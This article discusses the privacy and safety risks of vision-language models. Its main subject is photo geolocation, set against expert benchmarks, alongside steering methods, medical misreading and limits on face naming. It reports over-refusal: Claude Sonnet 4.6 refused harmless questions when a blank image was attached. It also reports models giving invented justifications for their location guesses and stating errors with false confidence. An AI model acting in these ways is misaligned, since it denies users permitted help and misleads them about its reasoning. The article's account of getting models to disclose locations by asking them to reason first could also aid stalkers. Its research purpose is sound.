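GPT-4o has by far the smallest median error, but it answered only one request in eight, presumably the easiest ones. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts every photograph. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about three times as well as the people.

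A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a Californian suburb can hold hundreds of homes, so even a "precise" answer often isn't an address. Photographs of private homes were also harder to locate. The share located to within 564 metres was 11.1 percentage points lower for homes without a recognisable person than for people photographed away from home. It was another 2.8 points lower for photographs showing both a recognisable person and a home, which are the most sensitive of the three kinds. Still, someone who has posted hundreds of photographs gives a stalker many chances to locate one.

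GPT-4o and Claude often failed to give an address, but this was weak protection. When Luo and colleagues asked the models to reason about the visual clues first, GPT-4o gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had left unanswered, and Claude Opus 4 for 94%. GPT-4o placed only 12% of these photographs within 564 metres of the right location, and Claude Opus 4 only 4%. The models may have held back partly because they couldn't work out the location, rather than to protect anyone's privacy.

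### Models against expert players

The best human players are still slightly better than models at naming the country where a photo was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) used 500 Street View scenes and three elite GeoGuessr players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. Casapu named the right country 97.3% of the time, and the other two 96.7% and 90.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%, while four small open models scored between 58% and 69%. The players' percentages appear to rest on only 150 of the scenes, so the small differences at the top don't mean much.

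The newest comparison dates from November 2026. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let 23 models turn, zoom and move around in stored Street View images before stating the coordinates of the starting point. Of these locations, 42 came from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championships of 2023 and 2024. A guess that is $d$ kilometres off scores

$$S(d)=5000\,e^{-10d/14{,}917}$$

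points, so a perfect guess scores 5,000 and one that is 1,000 kilometres off about 2,560. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average, 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 kilometres.

The players and the models each had advantages. The players had one minute per round and could place their guess on a map, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map. Counting only the better of two guesses also favors the humans.

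Opus 4.8 did even better when Mao and colleagues didn't let it move from its starting point, averaging 4,646 points, which corresponds to an error of about 110 kilometres. It could still turn around on the spot, which a photograph doesn't allow, but it evidently didn't need to move to a street sign.

Many of the low scores in this test came from models that gave no answer. Across all 23 models, 45.7% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or gave a "don't know" response. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on a second set of 80 locations, but 4,324 on those it answered. It may have answered only the easier ones. Even so, its low average doesn't show that it is bad at locating pictures, and is no reason for people who worry about being found to feel safe.

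Models are much better at identifying the country in a photograph than the street. In a separate set of questions, the five strongest models named the right country in 81.5% to 88.9% of cases, but the right street in three to five cases out of 11.

Most people are far less accurate than the finalists. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six volunteers, from beginners to intermediate players, over 380 rounds. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres, and the paper concludes that leading models beat non-experts.

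Distance errors from different tests are hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 15 kilometres on the Californian photographs it gave an answer for and 134 kilometres in *Learning to Wander* (2026), where it was the most accurate model. Photographs from a few large Californian cities are probably easier to place than photographs from all over the world. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

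### Which clues give a place away

In an interview with Georgia Tech (2026), Casapu says he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. After identifying the country, he looks at vegetation, landscape and architecture. The three players in the study by Talreja and colleagues also mentioned infrastructure most often. Some of their clues were specific to the game, such as the Street View car and the quality of its camera. Ordinary photographs lack these clues, so results from the game may not fully apply to holiday pictures.

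Luo and colleagues examined 596 answers in which o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had named the right metropolitan area, and sorted the clues the models mentioned into 102 categories. The most common included vegetation, lighting, and regional styles of building and design. The models also mentioned number plates, street signs and waste collection equipment. Blurring the obvious clues gave only limited protection because the models could use others.

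These lists show the reasons the models gave, which may differ from what they relied on. Talreja and colleagues scored models' explanations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched an expert's. The experts' explanations scored about 57 when compared with one another. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models, at 44, and the small open models scored between 22 and 29. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible details.

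Talreja and colleagues observed that models tend to pick a location first and then list features that would justify it, some of which aren't in the picture. So a user who asks a model which details to remove from a photograph before posting it may get a misleading answer.

### Deciding how much to reveal

Refusing every question about location would make a model less useful, since there is no harm in telling a tourist which cathedral is in a picture. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that people had sorted into three levels, according to how precisely a model may give the location. For the most private scenes, a model should not name even the country. For others it may name the country or city, and for public landmarks it may name the exact place.

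Four small open models revealed too much in 23% to 44% of cases and too little in 9% to 41%. Their internal states contained some information about how much to reveal. The models' replies revealed the right amount 28% to 47% of the time, but a simple classifier using a model's internal vector from just before the reply identified the right amount 54% to 59% of the time.

Chen and colleagues used this to build a remedy that needs no retraining of the model. From example pictures, they calculated a direction $a$ along which the internal vectors move as scenes become more private. For a new picture with the vector $h$, the software computes

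$$u=(h-\bar h)\cdot a$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector over the examples. If $u$ is above an upper limit, the software pushes the model towards a vaguer reply, and if it is below a lower limit, towards a more exact one. In between, it does nothing. In Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced excessive disclosure from 43.6% to 30.7% and raised the share of replies at the right level from 47.3% to 58.5%. Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt barely helped. Retraining the model reduced excessive disclosure much further, to 13.2%, but made it too vague twice as often as steering did.

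A remedy that leaves three in ten replies too revealing is not ready for use in a product. But judging the scene rather than the question is sensible, because a stalker and a tourist may ask the same thing.

Commercial models seem to have few specific limits on locating photographs. The image guides from Anthropic and OpenAI do not list it among the things their models refuse, although both companies also have general usage policies. *Where on Earth?* (2025) calls for models to learn when to decline requests for an exact location, because of the risk of stalking and targeted harassment. Outside filters don't yet catch these requests either. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, labelled Luo and colleagues' inputs safe.

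### Harmless words with a harmless picture

Suppose a camper asks how to keep a charcoal grill burning overnight and attaches a photograph of the grill inside a tent. If the model explains how, the camper could die of carbon monoxide poisoning. A filter that checks the text and the image separately will miss the danger, because each is ordinary on its own.

OpenAI was already working on such combinations in 2023. It took harmful written requests and replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill". After training on such examples, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. This is an easier problem than the tent example, because the user's intention is still harmful and the model only has to put the sentence back together.

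The tent is closer to the cases in *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, MSSBench, pairs the same kind of request with one scene where it is safe and another where it isn't, so a model that always answers or always refuses gets half of the cases right. The models of 2024 did poorly on it. To do well, a model has to detect a danger that the user hasn't mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has refused harmless questions when a blank image was attached, which suggests that general caution is a poor substitute for detecting the danger.

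### Photographs from the laboratory

A picture can also help someone who is stuck on a difficult experiment, because a failed result is often easier to photograph than to describe. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of help with 322 questions, many with images, about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

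People disagree about what such a score means for the risk of biological weapons. Working out why an experiment failed usually takes experience, so a model that can do it could remove an obstacle for someone with no trained colleague to ask. But doing the experiment is much harder than answering a question about a photograph. A novice still has to obtain materials, carry out the steps skilfully and recognise which picture is worth sending to the model. The test also doesn't measure whether the advice leads to a successful experiment. Its results are good evidence that models have expert knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could achieve with it.

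### When the reading is wrong

The harm a misreading can do is clearest in medical images. In the surgical-video tests by Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, even the best model got one question in five wrong when nobody had planted false text.

GPT-4V's testers found that it could state errors in an authoritative tone, which makes an error rate of one in five more dangerous than if the model sounded unsure when it was wrong. It also recognised some poisonous mushrooms correctly, which may be worse than recognising none, because a few correct answers can persuade a user to trust the next one.

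Anthropic and OpenAI both advise against relying on their models for complex scans. Anthropic says in its guide that Claude can analyse general medical images but is not designed to interpret CT or MRI scans. OpenAI says its models are unsuitable for specialised images such as CT scans and warns against using them for medical advice. These warnings don't block such use, so a worried patient can still upload a scan and may get an answer.

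One error can also lead to others. In an experiment on verifying news photographs, described by Columbia Journalism Review, models that got the location wrong often went on to get the date and the photographer wrong too. Overall, the models were better at locations than at dates, and worst at naming the photographer.

### Current limits and their costs

Under Anthropic's policy, Claude refuses to name anyone in an image. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* describes the same policy for Amazon's Nova models. In 2025, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would still name famous people. OpenAI's system blocks CAPTCHAs for safety reasons, according to the company's current guide.

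There is a strong case for not naming strangers. If a model did, anyone could photograph a person on a train or at a protest, learn their name, and perhaps use it to find their employer or home. A wrong name could do as much damage to someone who was never there. A rule that allowed the model to name only famous people would help, but the model would still have to recognise a face before deciding whether the person was famous enough.

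Limits on describing or naming people in photographs particularly affect blind users. In 2023 Be My Eyes, a service for blind people, tested a tool based on GPT-4V that described their surroundings. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people they met looked like, which a sighted person learns at a glance. OpenAI decided to let the tool describe faces but not name them, and hoped to find a way to allow names later. A tool could perhaps recognise only friends whose pictures the user had saved, although those friends might not have agreed to it.

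Be My Eyes also told its users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. One tester had reported that the tool confidently described a dish that wasn't on the menu. Blind users are less able to check such claims, so the service let them switch to a human volunteer.

Blocking models from solving CAPTCHAs keeps a cheap and capable solver away from people who want to create fake accounts in bulk, and makes it harder for AI agents to enter services meant for humans. But it also prevents models from helping blind people who can't see the puzzle, and forces agents doing legitimate tasks to stop and alert their users.

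A limit on using models to work out where photographs were taken would hurt investigators more than any other limit. Bellingcat, a group that verifies images from wars and other events, ran 500 location tests in June 2025. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that ChatGPT o4-mini-high did best, and that Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted by Willison, compares using models for this work to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, because the work goes faster but somebody still has to check the result.

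An investigator trying to find out where an attack took place may have only a picture of an ordinary house. Under Chen and colleagues' approach, the model would probably treat the house as private and give the investigator the same vague answer it would give a stalker. A company could give verified journalists wider access, but it would then have to decide who counts as a journalist.
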